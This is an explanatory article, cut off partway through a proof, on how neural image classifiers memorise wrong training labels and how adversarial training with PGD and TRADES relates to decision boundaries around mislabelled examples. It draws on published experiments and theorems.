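# How neural networks memorise wrong labels, and how adversarial training smooths the decision boundary around them

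## What are noisy labels, memorisation and adversarial training?

Noisy labels are wrong labels in a classifier's training data, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" or a handwritten 7 labelled 1. A large neural network trained in the ordinary way on such data usually learns to reproduce nearly all of the wrong labels, which researchers call memorisation. Adversarial training is another way to train the same network. Researchers developed it for security, because a tiny, deliberate change to an image can change the class a network predicts. Networks trained this way also tend to leave many of the wrong labels unlearned.

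Research on wrong labels was mostly separate from research on adversarial attacks until Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, traced part of networks' vulnerability to these attacks to wrong labels in the training data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, then compared standard and adversarial training on data with wrong labels. Both groups used MNIST and CIFAR-10, two small image datasets that are still common benchmarks. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, dog, ship and truck.

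### Classifiers and decision boundaries

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use the example of predicting whether a mango is good from its colour and softness, each a number between 0 and 1. Every mango is then a point in a square, and a classifier divides the square into a part for "good" and a part for "not good". The line between the parts is the decision boundary. For CIFAR-10 images, the square becomes a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel, and there are ten classes. The decision boundary still runs wherever the highest-scoring class changes.

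A neural network computes class probabilities using many adjustable numbers called weights (θ in the formulas below). Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the probabilities match the given labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for one example equals −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the given label. It is near zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0, so one badly fitted example can outweigh many well-fitted ones. Standard training (ST) minimises this loss on the unmodified training inputs. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

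Training accuracy is the share of training examples for which the network predicts the given label. Test accuracy is the same share on examples not used in training, and it is used to estimate how well the network would do on new data. If a fifth of the training labels are wrong, a network with 100% training accuracy reproduces every error, while a network that always predicted the true class would score only 80%. In most experiments, researchers corrupt the training labels but not the test labels.

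Modern networks usually have more weights than training examples, a condition called overparameterisation. A version of the Inception network adapted to CIFAR-10 images has about 1.65 million weights, or 33 for every training image. According to older statistical intuition, a model this flexible should fit the random quirks of its training set and do badly on new data.

### Kinds of label noise

A mislabelled example is a training example whose label differs from its true class, and the noise rate is the fraction of training labels that are corrupted. To study label noise under controlled conditions, researchers usually start with a clean dataset and corrupt its labels by a rule. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) writes this rule as a transition matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i receives label j.

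Two such rules are common. Symmetric flipping picks the wrong label uniformly from the other classes. Pair flipping always uses the same wrong class, as when annotators confuse only two similar things. With ten classes and a noise rate of 0.2, a symmetric matrix has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2/9, about 0.022, everywhere else. A pair-flipping matrix also has 0.8 on the diagonal, but each row has a single 0.2 and zeros elsewhere. The expected label counts for the 5,000 cats in the CIFAR-10 training set, with dogs as the confusable class, are as follows.

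| Label given to a true cat | Symmetric flipping | Pair flipping |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| dog | about 111 | 1,000 |
| each of the other eight classes | about 111 | 0 |

Pair flipping is the harder case at the same noise rate, because all the mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label. Han and colleagues point out that at a rate of 0.45, the true label is only ten percentage points more common than the wrong one. Above 0.5, the wrong label is more common, and no method can recover the true class without further assumptions.

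Noise rates from different papers may not be directly comparable. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) distinguishes symmetric noise that excludes the true class from the draw, as in the table, from symmetric noise that includes it. If the true class is included, redrawing 20% of the labels over ten classes leaves only 18% of all labels wrong, because a tenth of the draws return the true class. The survey also lists label changes that researchers use for more realistic class-dependent noise on MNIST, such as 2 to 7 and 3 to 8.

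Human errors follow neither rule exactly. CIFAR-10N is a set of labels that crowd workers gave to the CIFAR-10 training images, and its noise rate is 9.0%, 17.2% or 40.2%, depending on how each image's label is chosen from the workers' answers. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited (2021)*, which introduced the dataset, used hypothesis tests to show that these errors depend on the individual image and differ substantially from synthetic noise that depends only on the class. For example, workers are more likely to mislabel an odd-looking cat than a typical one. Some caution is therefore needed when applying results on flipped labels to human ones.

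### Wrong labels in the standard datasets

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are not quite clean, although researchers treat them as clean when they add noise to them. Sanyal and colleagues checked by hand the training images that adversarially trained networks got wrong. They found plainly wrong labels in both training sets, and networks from standard training had fitted those labels. They would have missed any wrong labels that the adversarially trained networks had also fitted, so the total number is unknown.

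*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) counted wrong labels in benchmark test sets. An algorithm first flagged suspicious labels by comparing them with the predictions of a network that had not trained on those examples. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged image, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. On MNIST, the algorithm flagged 100 labels and the workers rejected 15, or 0.15% of the test set. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 275 and they rejected 54, or 0.54%. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes, the share was about 6%.

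These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the images that the algorithm did not flag. Some of the rejected labels are more doubtful than wrong. Of the 54 CIFAR-10 images, 32 had no majority among the workers on what the picture showed, and only 18 had a majority for the class that the algorithm proposed.

Still, half a percent is far below the 20% or 40% that experimenters typically inject. Rates that high occur in data collected from the web. Li and Zhu give estimates of about 18% for Food-101N, a set of food photographs from search engines and review sites, and 38.5% for Clothing1M, whose labels come from the text around pictures in online shops.

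### The random-label experiment

A network memorises an example when it predicts the given label only because that example was in the training set. This is hard to show with ordinary data, since the network might have predicted the label anyway from similar images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by replacing all the training labels with random ones, so that the images held no information about their labels. A network that could not memorise would score about 10% on the CIFAR-10 training set by guessing.

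They trained two convolutional networks (the usual type for images at the time) and two plain multi-layer perceptrons on the scrambled data, using the same training settings as for the true labels. The table shows the results without weight decay or data augmentation, two common methods for reducing overfitting.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
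|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. On ImageNet, with more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network reached a training accuracy of 95.20%. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. The networks thus learned whatever signal remained in the data and memorised the noise.

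The experiment mattered because it ruled out a natural explanation of why overparameterised networks did well on new images. On that explanation, training could reach only a small and simple part of all the functions the weights allow, too small to fit noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random labels count against this. Classical learning theory guarantees that if the set of reachable functions is simple enough for the amount of data, training error and error on new data will be close, whatever the labels are. Random labels force the error on new data up to 90%, so a network of limited capacity should also have shown a training error near 90%. The experimenters instead saw a training error near zero.

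The usual methods for preventing overfitting did not reliably stop this either. With both weight decay and dropout, the ImageNet network still fitted about 91% of its random labels. The small AlexNet was an exception, failing to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with weight decay.

A short theorem in the same paper shows that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n distinct points in d dimensions. The construction first projects the points onto a line, which takes d weights, so that no two coincide. It then places one unit just before each point on the line, and each unit outputs zero for everything to its left. The weight of the first unit sets the output at the first point, the weight of the second corrects the output at the second point without changing the first, and so on. For CIFAR-10 this comes to roughly 103,000 weights, about a sixteenth as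 many as the small Inception has. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, so it took the experiment to show that ordinary training finds them.

Newer networks behave in the same way. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, on noisy data for 40 epochs with plain cross-entropy. By the end, the networks predicted 99–100% of the wrong labels, including the human errors in CIFAR-10N. They learned these labels late, after fitting most of the correct ones. Networks therefore have enough capacity to memorise wrong labels, so whatever prevents it has to come from the training.

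### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that looks natural but contains a small, carefully chosen change that makes the network give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations (2026)* gives the example of a network that correctly classifies a picture of a panda but misclassifies a second picture that a person cannot tell from the first. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the effect and found such changes by searching for those that most increased the network's error.

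Researchers define "small" using a perturbation ball around each input x, which contains all inputs x′ within a distance ε of x. The distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, which means that no value may change by more than 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

Natural accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs that an attack has perturbed within the ball. In principle, an input counts as robustly correct only if the prediction is right everywhere in its ball. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses this strict definition to split the robust error into inputs that the network gets wrong even without a perturbation, and inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so that a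 permitted change can carry them across. In practice, nobody can check every point in a ball, so the reported robust accuracy depends on the attack. A weak attack misses some of the points where the prediction is wrong and makes the robust accuracy look higher than it is.

### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Adversarial training (AT) minimises the loss on the worst input within the ball around each training input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses. For n training examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, a network f with weights θ, and a loss ℓ, the objective is

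$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x_i' \in B_\varepsilon(x_i)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is an attack. With the weights held fixed, it finds the point x′ᵢ in the ball B around xᵢ where the loss is highest. The outer minimum is ordinary training on these points. If the loss is low even at the worst point in a ball, the network predicts the given label throughout that ball.

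No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it with repeated small steps. It starts at the training input or at a random point near it and applies the update

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\,\ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Training normally takes gradients with respect to the weights, but here the weights are fixed and the gradient is taken with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction, giving +1 for a pixel value that should increase and −1 for one that should decrease. Because the ball limits each pixel value separately, the most effective small step changes every pixel value by the full step size α. The projection Π then returns the result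 to the ball, which for this distance means capping the change to each pixel value at ε.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, used ten steps with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a typical setting. If the attack starts from the unperturbed image, a pixel with value 100 whose gradient stays positive moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108, the edge of the ball. The fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection puts it back at 108. The remaining steps are still useful because the gradient of some pixels changes sign as the rest of the image changes. A single step with α equal to ε is the older fast gradient sign method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

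To test how close PGD comes to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points in the balls around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though there could still be a rare point with a higher loss that gradients fail to reach. Training with PGD is slow because each weight update requires a series of PGD steps. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues put the slowdown at typically more than tenfold.

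### TRADES

The procedure just described, which minimises the loss on perturbed inputs only, goes by the name PGD-AT. Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative, TRADES, which keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for predictions that change within the ball. In the notation that Dong and colleagues use, it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \beta \max_{x_i' \in B_\varepsilon(x_i)} D\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i')\big)\Big\}$$

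Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of class probabilities differs from another and is zero when they agree. PGD now searches the ball for the point where the prediction differs most from the prediction at the centre. It has to start slightly off the centre, because the divergence is at its minimum at the centre and its gradient there is zero.

The number β sets the relative weight of the two terms. In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a mid-sized convolutional network, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from about 27% to 51% and lowered natural accuracy from 91% to 82%. On a larger network with β = 6, TRADES reached a natural accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.61% under a 20-step PGD attack. The PGD-AT network of Mądry's group reached 87.30% and 47.04% under the same attack. A network of the same type with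 standard training had a natural accuracy of 95.29%, so both methods lowered natural accuracy considerably.

For noisy labels, the important difference between PGD-AT and TRADES is where the label y appears. In PGD-AT it enters at the perturbed point, so a wrong label pulls the prediction towards the wrong class at the point in the ball where the network currently fits that label worst. In TRADES it enters only at the centre. The penalty contains no label and pushes predictions in the rest of the ball to match the one at the centre, right or wrong, which is also why TRADES can use unlabelled images. The two methods behave much alike on ordinary data, but Dong and colleagues found that they behave differently when all the labels are random.

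## How does standard training fit a mislabelled example?

Standard training fits the correct labels first and the wrong ones later. In between, the network predicts the true class of most mislabelled examples, even though this raises its loss. It then gradually memorises the wrong labels, each of which creates a region of wrong predictions around its example.

### Two phases of learning

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) timed both phases on MNIST. They replaced a share of the labels with other digits chosen uniformly at random, and trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of 512 units for 200 epochs. After every epoch, they recorded the network's predictions for the mislabelled examples. The table gives averages over ten runs.

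| Noise rate | Mislabelled examples given their true class at epoch 5 | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch with 50% of wrong labels memorised | Epoch with 90% memorised | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96.3% | 5.6 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 0.4 | 95.7% | 4.9 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 0.6 | 93.8% | 4.1 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
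| 0.8 | 82.8% | 3.1 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, the network predicted the assigned wrong label for at most 3% of the mislabelled examples. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, when test accuracy was already past its peak. At every noise rate, the network took longer to go from memorising 50% of the mislabelled examples to 90% than it took to reach 50%. It predicted a third class for some examples before memorising them. At a noise rate of 0.8, around epoch 16, it predicted neither the true class nor the assigned label for 36% of the mislabelled examples.

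Larger networks show the same order. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, found it with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found it on both datasets with 20% to 80% of the labels randomised. In the 2017 experiments, the networks reached their best validation accuracy before they fitted most of the training set, and validation accuracy then fell as they fitted the noise.

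Arpit and colleagues also looked for a reason in the examples themselves. They trained a perceptron for one epoch from 100 different random starts and counted how often it misclassified each example. With true labels, it classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. With random labels, error rates varied much less between examples. An example that is easy from any starting point presumably shares a pattern with many others, and most randomly labelled examples have no such pattern.

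### Why the correct labels come first

The gradient of the loss explains why shared patterns win at the start. A network first computes a score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: p for class c is exp(z) for that class divided by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. Let y be 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of class c is then

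$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = p_c - y_c$$

Gradient descent raises a class's score when the derivative of the loss with respect to that score is negative, and lowers it when the derivative is positive. Suppose the network assigns a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.7 for cat and 0.2 for dog.

| Class | Probability | p − y if the label is "cat" | p − y if the label is "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
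| cat | 0.70 | −0.30 | +0.70 |
| dog | 0.20 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| the other eight together | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The correct label raises the cat score and lowers the dog score. The wrong label does the reverse, and more strongly, because the network currently fits it worse. To get from scores to weights, Liu and colleagues multiply these numbers by the Jacobian of the network, which records how each score responds to each weight:

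$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta z(x_i)\,\big(p_i - y_i\big)$$

The Jacobian depends on the image and the current weights but not on the label, so at a given step label noise affects the gradient only through p − y.

In the earlier example of symmetric noise, 4,000 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 cats are labelled "cat" and about 111 are given each other label. At the start of training, every class has a probability of about 0.1. Summed over all the cats, p − y is 4,000 × (−0.9) + 1,000 × 0.1 = −3,500 for the cat score and 111 × (−0.9) + 4,889 × 0.1, or about +389, for the dog score. If the cats share features, updating the weights on those features raises the cat score for all of them, including the 1,000 with wrong labels.

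If the network used only features that all the cats share, the summed gradient would reach zero at a probability of 0.8 for cat and about 0.022 for each other class, and the network would still predict "cat" for every cat. Each correctly labelled cat would then contribute −0.2 to the gradient for the cat score and each mislabelled one +0.8, so the 4,000 correct labels would balance the 1,000 wrong ones (4,000 × 0.2 = 1,000 × 0.8). The loss could then fall further only if the network found features that separate the mislabelled cats from the others. In real training the phases overlap, so there is no clear stopping point, but the arithmetic shows why the wrong labels have more influence as the network gets better at the task.

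Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier with two classes. Each input is a unit vector, v for one class and −v for the other, plus random Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each of p dimensions. With probability Δ, a fair coin decides the label, so about Δ/2 of the labels are wrong. For small enough σ, and with p somewhat below the number of examples n (p/n between 1 − Δ/2 and 1), they showed three things that hold with probability approaching 1 as n and p grow:

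- Up to some time T, gradient descent moves in a direction well correlated with v, and accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against their true classes, is higher at T than at the start.
- Over the same period, the p − y terms shrink for correctly labelled examples and grow for mislabelled ones.
- If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every wrong label.

In this model, the shared part of each input has length 1, while the individual noise has length about σ√p, which is much greater. The shared parts add up across examples and the individual parts partly cancel, so v dominates the early steps. Once the classifier has learned v, the gradient shifts to directions at right angles to it, and a high-dimensional space has enough of these to fit all the wrong labels. The theorem covers only this simple model, but it shows that the two phases can occur without depth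 or any special property of neural networks.

The argument depends on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones, which is less true under pair flipping. With the same cats and a noise rate of 0.2, all 1,000 wrong labels are "dog", and the initial sum for the dog score becomes −500. The early updates therefore raise the dog score too, though only a seventh as strongly as the cat score. Baygorrea and Gomes saw the effect at a pair-flip rate of 0.4. After one epoch, their network predicted the wrong label for 21.0% of the mislabelled digits. But it had memorised hardly any of them, because it also predicted the same wrong classes for 19.4% of all the images of those digits, whatever their labels. Correcting for this chance level raises the time taken to memorise the first tenth of the wrong labels from 1.8 epochs to 6.9.

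The most extreme case had no correct labels. When every training label was a wrong digit, chosen uniformly from the other nine, test accuracy ended at 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The labels still followed a pattern, since an image of a 7 was never labelled 7, and the network learned it. With labels drawn uniformly from all ten digits, the pattern disappeared and test accuracy was 10.1%. So in the early phase of training, the network mainly learns whatever is common to many examples, which with ordinary label noise is the true class.

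### Fitting wrong labels one by one

Under symmetric noise, the mislabelled cats have nothing in common that would predict their labels, so the network has to fit them using features specific to each image. Arpit and colleagues found signs of this by measuring how much the loss during training depended on each training example. A minority of examples had a large effect when the network trained on small MNIST images with true labels, but virtually all did when it trained on random data.

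Different networks also fit mislabelled examples differently. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) compared networks trained on the same data and concluded that they learn the data in one way but can memorise it in many. In *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, Lei, He and colleagues (2022) measured how often repeated training runs assigned different classes to the same new image, using artificially generated CIFAR images. This happened more often as label noise increased, which would be expected if the runs learn the same shared patterns but fit the rest differently.

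Baygorrea and Gomes tested whether the network had memorised individual labels or only learned the noise rule. Their measure is

$$\frac{I(\hat{Y};\,\tilde{Y}\mid Y)}{H(\tilde{Y}\mid Y)}$$

where Y is the true class, Ỹ the given label and Ŷ the prediction. The numerator is the information that the prediction carries about the given label when the true class is already known, and the denominator is the most it could carry. The ratio is 0 if predictions do not depend on which examples have wrong labels, and 1 if the network reproduces every label. After 200 epochs it was between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training set. On test images with fresh wrong labels drawn by the same rule, it was at most 0.031, and the upward bias of the estimate in finite samples can account for that much. The network had therefore memorised particular labels. The result covers one architecture and synthetic noise, and none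 of the main runs on noisy data reached 99.9% training accuracy.

To memorise a label, a network needs features that identify the individual image. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for such features in a ViT-B/32, a mid-sized vision transformer, trained on ImageNet. They gave every training image an additional random label, one of 100,000, and trained a single linear layer to predict it from the network's final features. Its gradients did not reach the rest of the network, which trained only on the normal labels. The linear layer learned to predict about 70% of the random labels. It failed when they trained it on the features of an untrained network, so the identifying information came from training. A linear layer attached after the first transformer block recovered almost none of the random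 labels, while layers attached deeper in the network recovered many.

In another experiment, Becker and colleagues corrupted 10% of the ImageNet labels and added a penalty that made the random labels harder to read from the features. Training accuracy on the mislabelled images fell, while accuracy on the others stayed high even under strong penalties. With stronger weight decay, the random labels that could be read from the features and the wrong labels that the network memorised both fell to nearly zero. In these runs, the network memorised fewer wrong labels when its features contained less information about individual images.

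A linear layer's ability to predict an image's random label doesn't show that the network has memorised that example. A stricter test trains networks with and without the example and checks whether including it changes the prediction for it. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, Becker and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between the score from this test and how reliably the linear layer predicted an image's random label. Features that identify an image make it possible to memorise its label, but memorisation may be unnecessary if similar images already lead the network to the right answer.

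It is less clear where in the network the wrong label is memorised. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) compared which images lie close together in the hidden layers of networks trained with and without noise. In large networks, moderate noise barely changed the hidden layers and mainly affected the class scores. This suggests that the network still represents a mislabelled cat much like other cats and assigns the wrong label at the last step. But when Becker and colleagues penalised only the last block of their transformer, the identifying information increased in blocks 2 to 6, so the location seems to depend on the constraints imposed during training.

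### Isolated regions and how to count them

Fitting a wrong label also changes the network's predictions for nearby images. Suppose the network gives a cat image mislabelled as a dog a "dog" score that exceeds every other score by a margin m, and that this margin changes by at most L per unit of distance. The network must then predict "dog" everywhere within a distance of m/L. If it correctly classifies the surrounding images as cats, this region is part of an isolated pocket of wrong predictions around one training example.

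Arpit and colleagues found indirect evidence that fitting noise adds decision boundaries. For each validation image, they searched a box around it, 0.3 wide in each direction on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, for a point with a different predicted class. The share of images with such a point rose sharply as the networks moved from fitting real patterns to fitting wrong labels. On training images, the share rose and later fell. They attribute the fall to cross-entropy, which keeps pushing the boundary away from an example after the network has fitted it. If they are right, the region around a wrong label should tend to grow with further training.

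No one can map the regions of a 3,072-dimensional space in full, so researchers look at slices. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) uses planes through three images x₁, x₂ and x₃, spanned by the differences x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₁. Each point on the plane is a blend of the three images, and the network assigns it a class. Colouring a grid of these points by class gives a map of the decision regions between and just around the images. When the three images had shuffled pixels, the maps were nearly uniform, because training shapes the boundary mostly near real images.

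They drew these maps for ResNet-18 networks of different widths, trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with either clean labels or 20% wrong ones. The width k is the number of filters in the first stage, and a standard ResNet-18 has k = 64. With noisy labels, test error fell as width increased to k = 4, rose to a peak at k = 10 and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the network can fit all its training labels. On the planes, the networks near k = 10 had many small, irregular regions that changed from one training run to the next. Very narrow and very wide networks had few regions, and their edges were smooth.

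In *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) counted the regions in such maps. They took 500 triplets of training images, each from a single class, and evaluated 2,500 evenly spaced points on the plane through each triplet. A region is a connected set of points with the same predicted class, and fragmentation is the average number of regions per plane. If a network predicted the shared class everywhere on a plane, the count would be 1. They trained convolutional networks of widths 4 to 64 on CIFAR-10, with the original labels and with 10% of them changed. Fragmentation followed test error, peaking near the interpolation threshold and falling again beyond it, and was higher with the changed labels. It also tracked validation error during training.

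The cause of the fragmentation is unknown. Mouton and colleagues ruled out unusually large weights and found fragmentation in every hidden layer, with less in deeper layers. They also tested how well their measures predicted other networks' generalisation. On average, the area covered by foreign classes (those that none of the three images belonged to) was a better predictor than the number of regions. A few large wrong regions may therefore matter more than many tiny ones.

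These counts are limited evidence about isolated regions. The planes that Somepalli and colleagues show for noisy training pass through correctly labelled images, and a two-dimensional slice will almost never pass through another training point by accident. A standard-width network that fits all 50,000 labels makes a wrong prediction at each of the 10,000 mislabelled examples, yet its planes look smooth. The fragments near the threshold show that predictions are irregular between images, but the smooth planes of wide networks don't show what happens around the mislabelled examples. Counting patches on a plane can also overstate the number of regions, because patches that look separate may connect outside the plane.

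### How large are the regions?

Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, found that large deep networks do not fit noisy points the way a high-degree polynomial can, with a narrow spike at the point and a close match to the true curve elsewhere. Many descriptions borrow that intuition from curve fitting and assume that the region around a wrong label is small. Becker and colleagues, for instance, draw memorisation as small isolated regions around individual samples, but their drawing is a schematic and not a measurement.

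They measured the surroundings of every training image along paths of slightly altered copies. To alter an image, they treated each colour channel as a 32 × 32 matrix and split it by singular value decomposition into 32 components of decreasing weight. Deleting one of the weaker components gives a copy very close to the original, and deleting more gives copies further away. Joining the copies in order produces a path π that starts at the image. For P paths around an image xₙ with given label yₙ, the measure is

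$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{1}{\operatorname{len}(\pi_p)}\int_{\pi_p}\sigma(x, y_n)\,dx$$

Here σ can be any quantity measured at a point on the path, such as the loss, whether the network still predicts the given label, or how steeply the loss changes with the input. Longer paths cover a larger volume around the image. Gamba and colleagues then averaged the results separately for the correctly labelled and the mislabelled images.

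In one experiment on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, convolutional networks with base widths from 1 to 64 reached the interpolation threshold at a width of 15. The smallest networks fitted mostly the correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones. Networks near the threshold fitted both, but the loss was low only close to each training image and rose quickly as the image was altered, especially if it was mislabelled. The largest networks predicted the given label, right or wrong, with high confidence across the whole range of altered copies, and the loss around each image was nearly flat. In terms of the m/L bound, the largest networks had a larger margin and a smaller slope than those near the threshold.

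Large networks nevertheless do better on test images than networks near the threshold. Gamba and colleagues suggest that smoothness helps around the correct labels, which are the majority, and hurts around the wrong ones. They tested this on CIFAR-100 by corrupting 80% of the labels in 20 randomly chosen classes and leaving the other 80 classes unchanged. The second fall in test error appeared only for the unchanged classes, as their explanation predicts.

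The final test accuracies of Baygorrea and Gomes also suggest that the regions around mislabelled images are not very small. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training image would score 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% at the four noise rates if that image always showed the same digit as the test image. Their perceptron did only a little better at the first three rates, with 85.5%, 65.9% and 43.0%, and no better at the highest, with 20.0%. Since the MNIST test digits come from different writers than the training digits, the wrong labels affected predictions well beyond the images that carried them. Test accuracy alone cannot show whether those errors lie in separate pockets or in large regions that have merged.

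"Small" therefore describes sharp fits near the interpolation threshold fairly well, but not the fits of large networks trained for a long time. "Isolated" is partly an assumption, because Gamba and colleagues found that the wrong prediction extends far along their paths but did not trace where it ends or whether the region joins the main region of the wrong class. When they trained ResNets in a more usual way, with data augmentation and batch normalisation (a common method of rescaling activations during training), the trends were the same, but predictions became less reliable on the longest paths. In those networks, at least, the wrong prediction sometimes ends within the range they measured.

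Gamba and colleagues' results do not carry over directly to the perturbation balls of adversarial training. Their measure averages over altered copies that follow a few natural-looking directions, whereas an attack searches for the worst point in the ball. They note that their sampling is unlikely to hit adversarial directions. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance d from an image, a step straight towards it crosses after d. A random step in 3,072 dimensions typically has only about 1/√3072, or 1/55, of its length perpendicular to the boundary, so even if it heads towards the boundary, it crosses only after about 55d. A network can therefore predict "dog" for a mislabelled cat across a wide range of ordinary variations, even when the image lies very close to the boundary in the direction an attack would find.

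## Why does a memorised wrong label make nearby inputs easy to attack?

An attacker can make a network misclassify a photograph of a cat if the photograph's perturbation ball contains a point where the network predicts another class. A training example whose wrong label the network has memorised can be such a point. If a cat labelled "dog" lies within ε of a correctly classified cat, changing the second image into the first changes the prediction to "dog". Sanyal and colleagues used this observation to prove a theorem about how much of the data becomes attackable. The theorem covers every classifier that fits the wrong labels, however small its regions of wrong predictions are.

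### The theorem and its proof

The adversarial error at radius r is the probability that a new input has some point within distance r where the prediction differs from the input's true class. It equals one minus the robust accuracy against a perfect attack.

The theorem applies when much of the data lies in a limited number of balls. Let ζ be a finite set of centres, |ζ| their number, and B(s) the ball of radius ρ around the centre s. There must be constants c₁ ≥ c₂ > 0 such that

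$$P\Big(\bigcup_{s\in\zeta} B_\rho(s)\Big)\ \ge\ c_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(B_\rho(s)\big)\ \ge\ \frac{c_2}{|\zeta|}\ \text{ for every } s\in\zeta$$

So the balls together hold at least a share c₁ of the data, and no single ball is too empty. Each ball must also contain inputs of only one class. Now draw m training examples independently and flip each label with probability η. If

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{|\zeta|}{\eta\, c_2}\,\ln\frac{|\zeta|}{\delta}$$

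then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ at radius 2ρ.

The proof starts with a single ball. Each training example lands in it with probability at least c₂/|ζ|, and noise flips the label with probability η. The chance that none of the m examples is a mislabelled one in this ball is therefore at most

$$\Big(1-\frac{\eta c_2}{|\zeta|}\Big)^m\ \le\ \exp\Big(-\frac{m\,\eta c_2}{|\zeta|}\Big)\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{|\zeta|}$$

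where the last step uses the condition on m. The union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, extends this to all the balls. The probability that any of the |ζ| balls lacks a mislabelled example is at most δ.

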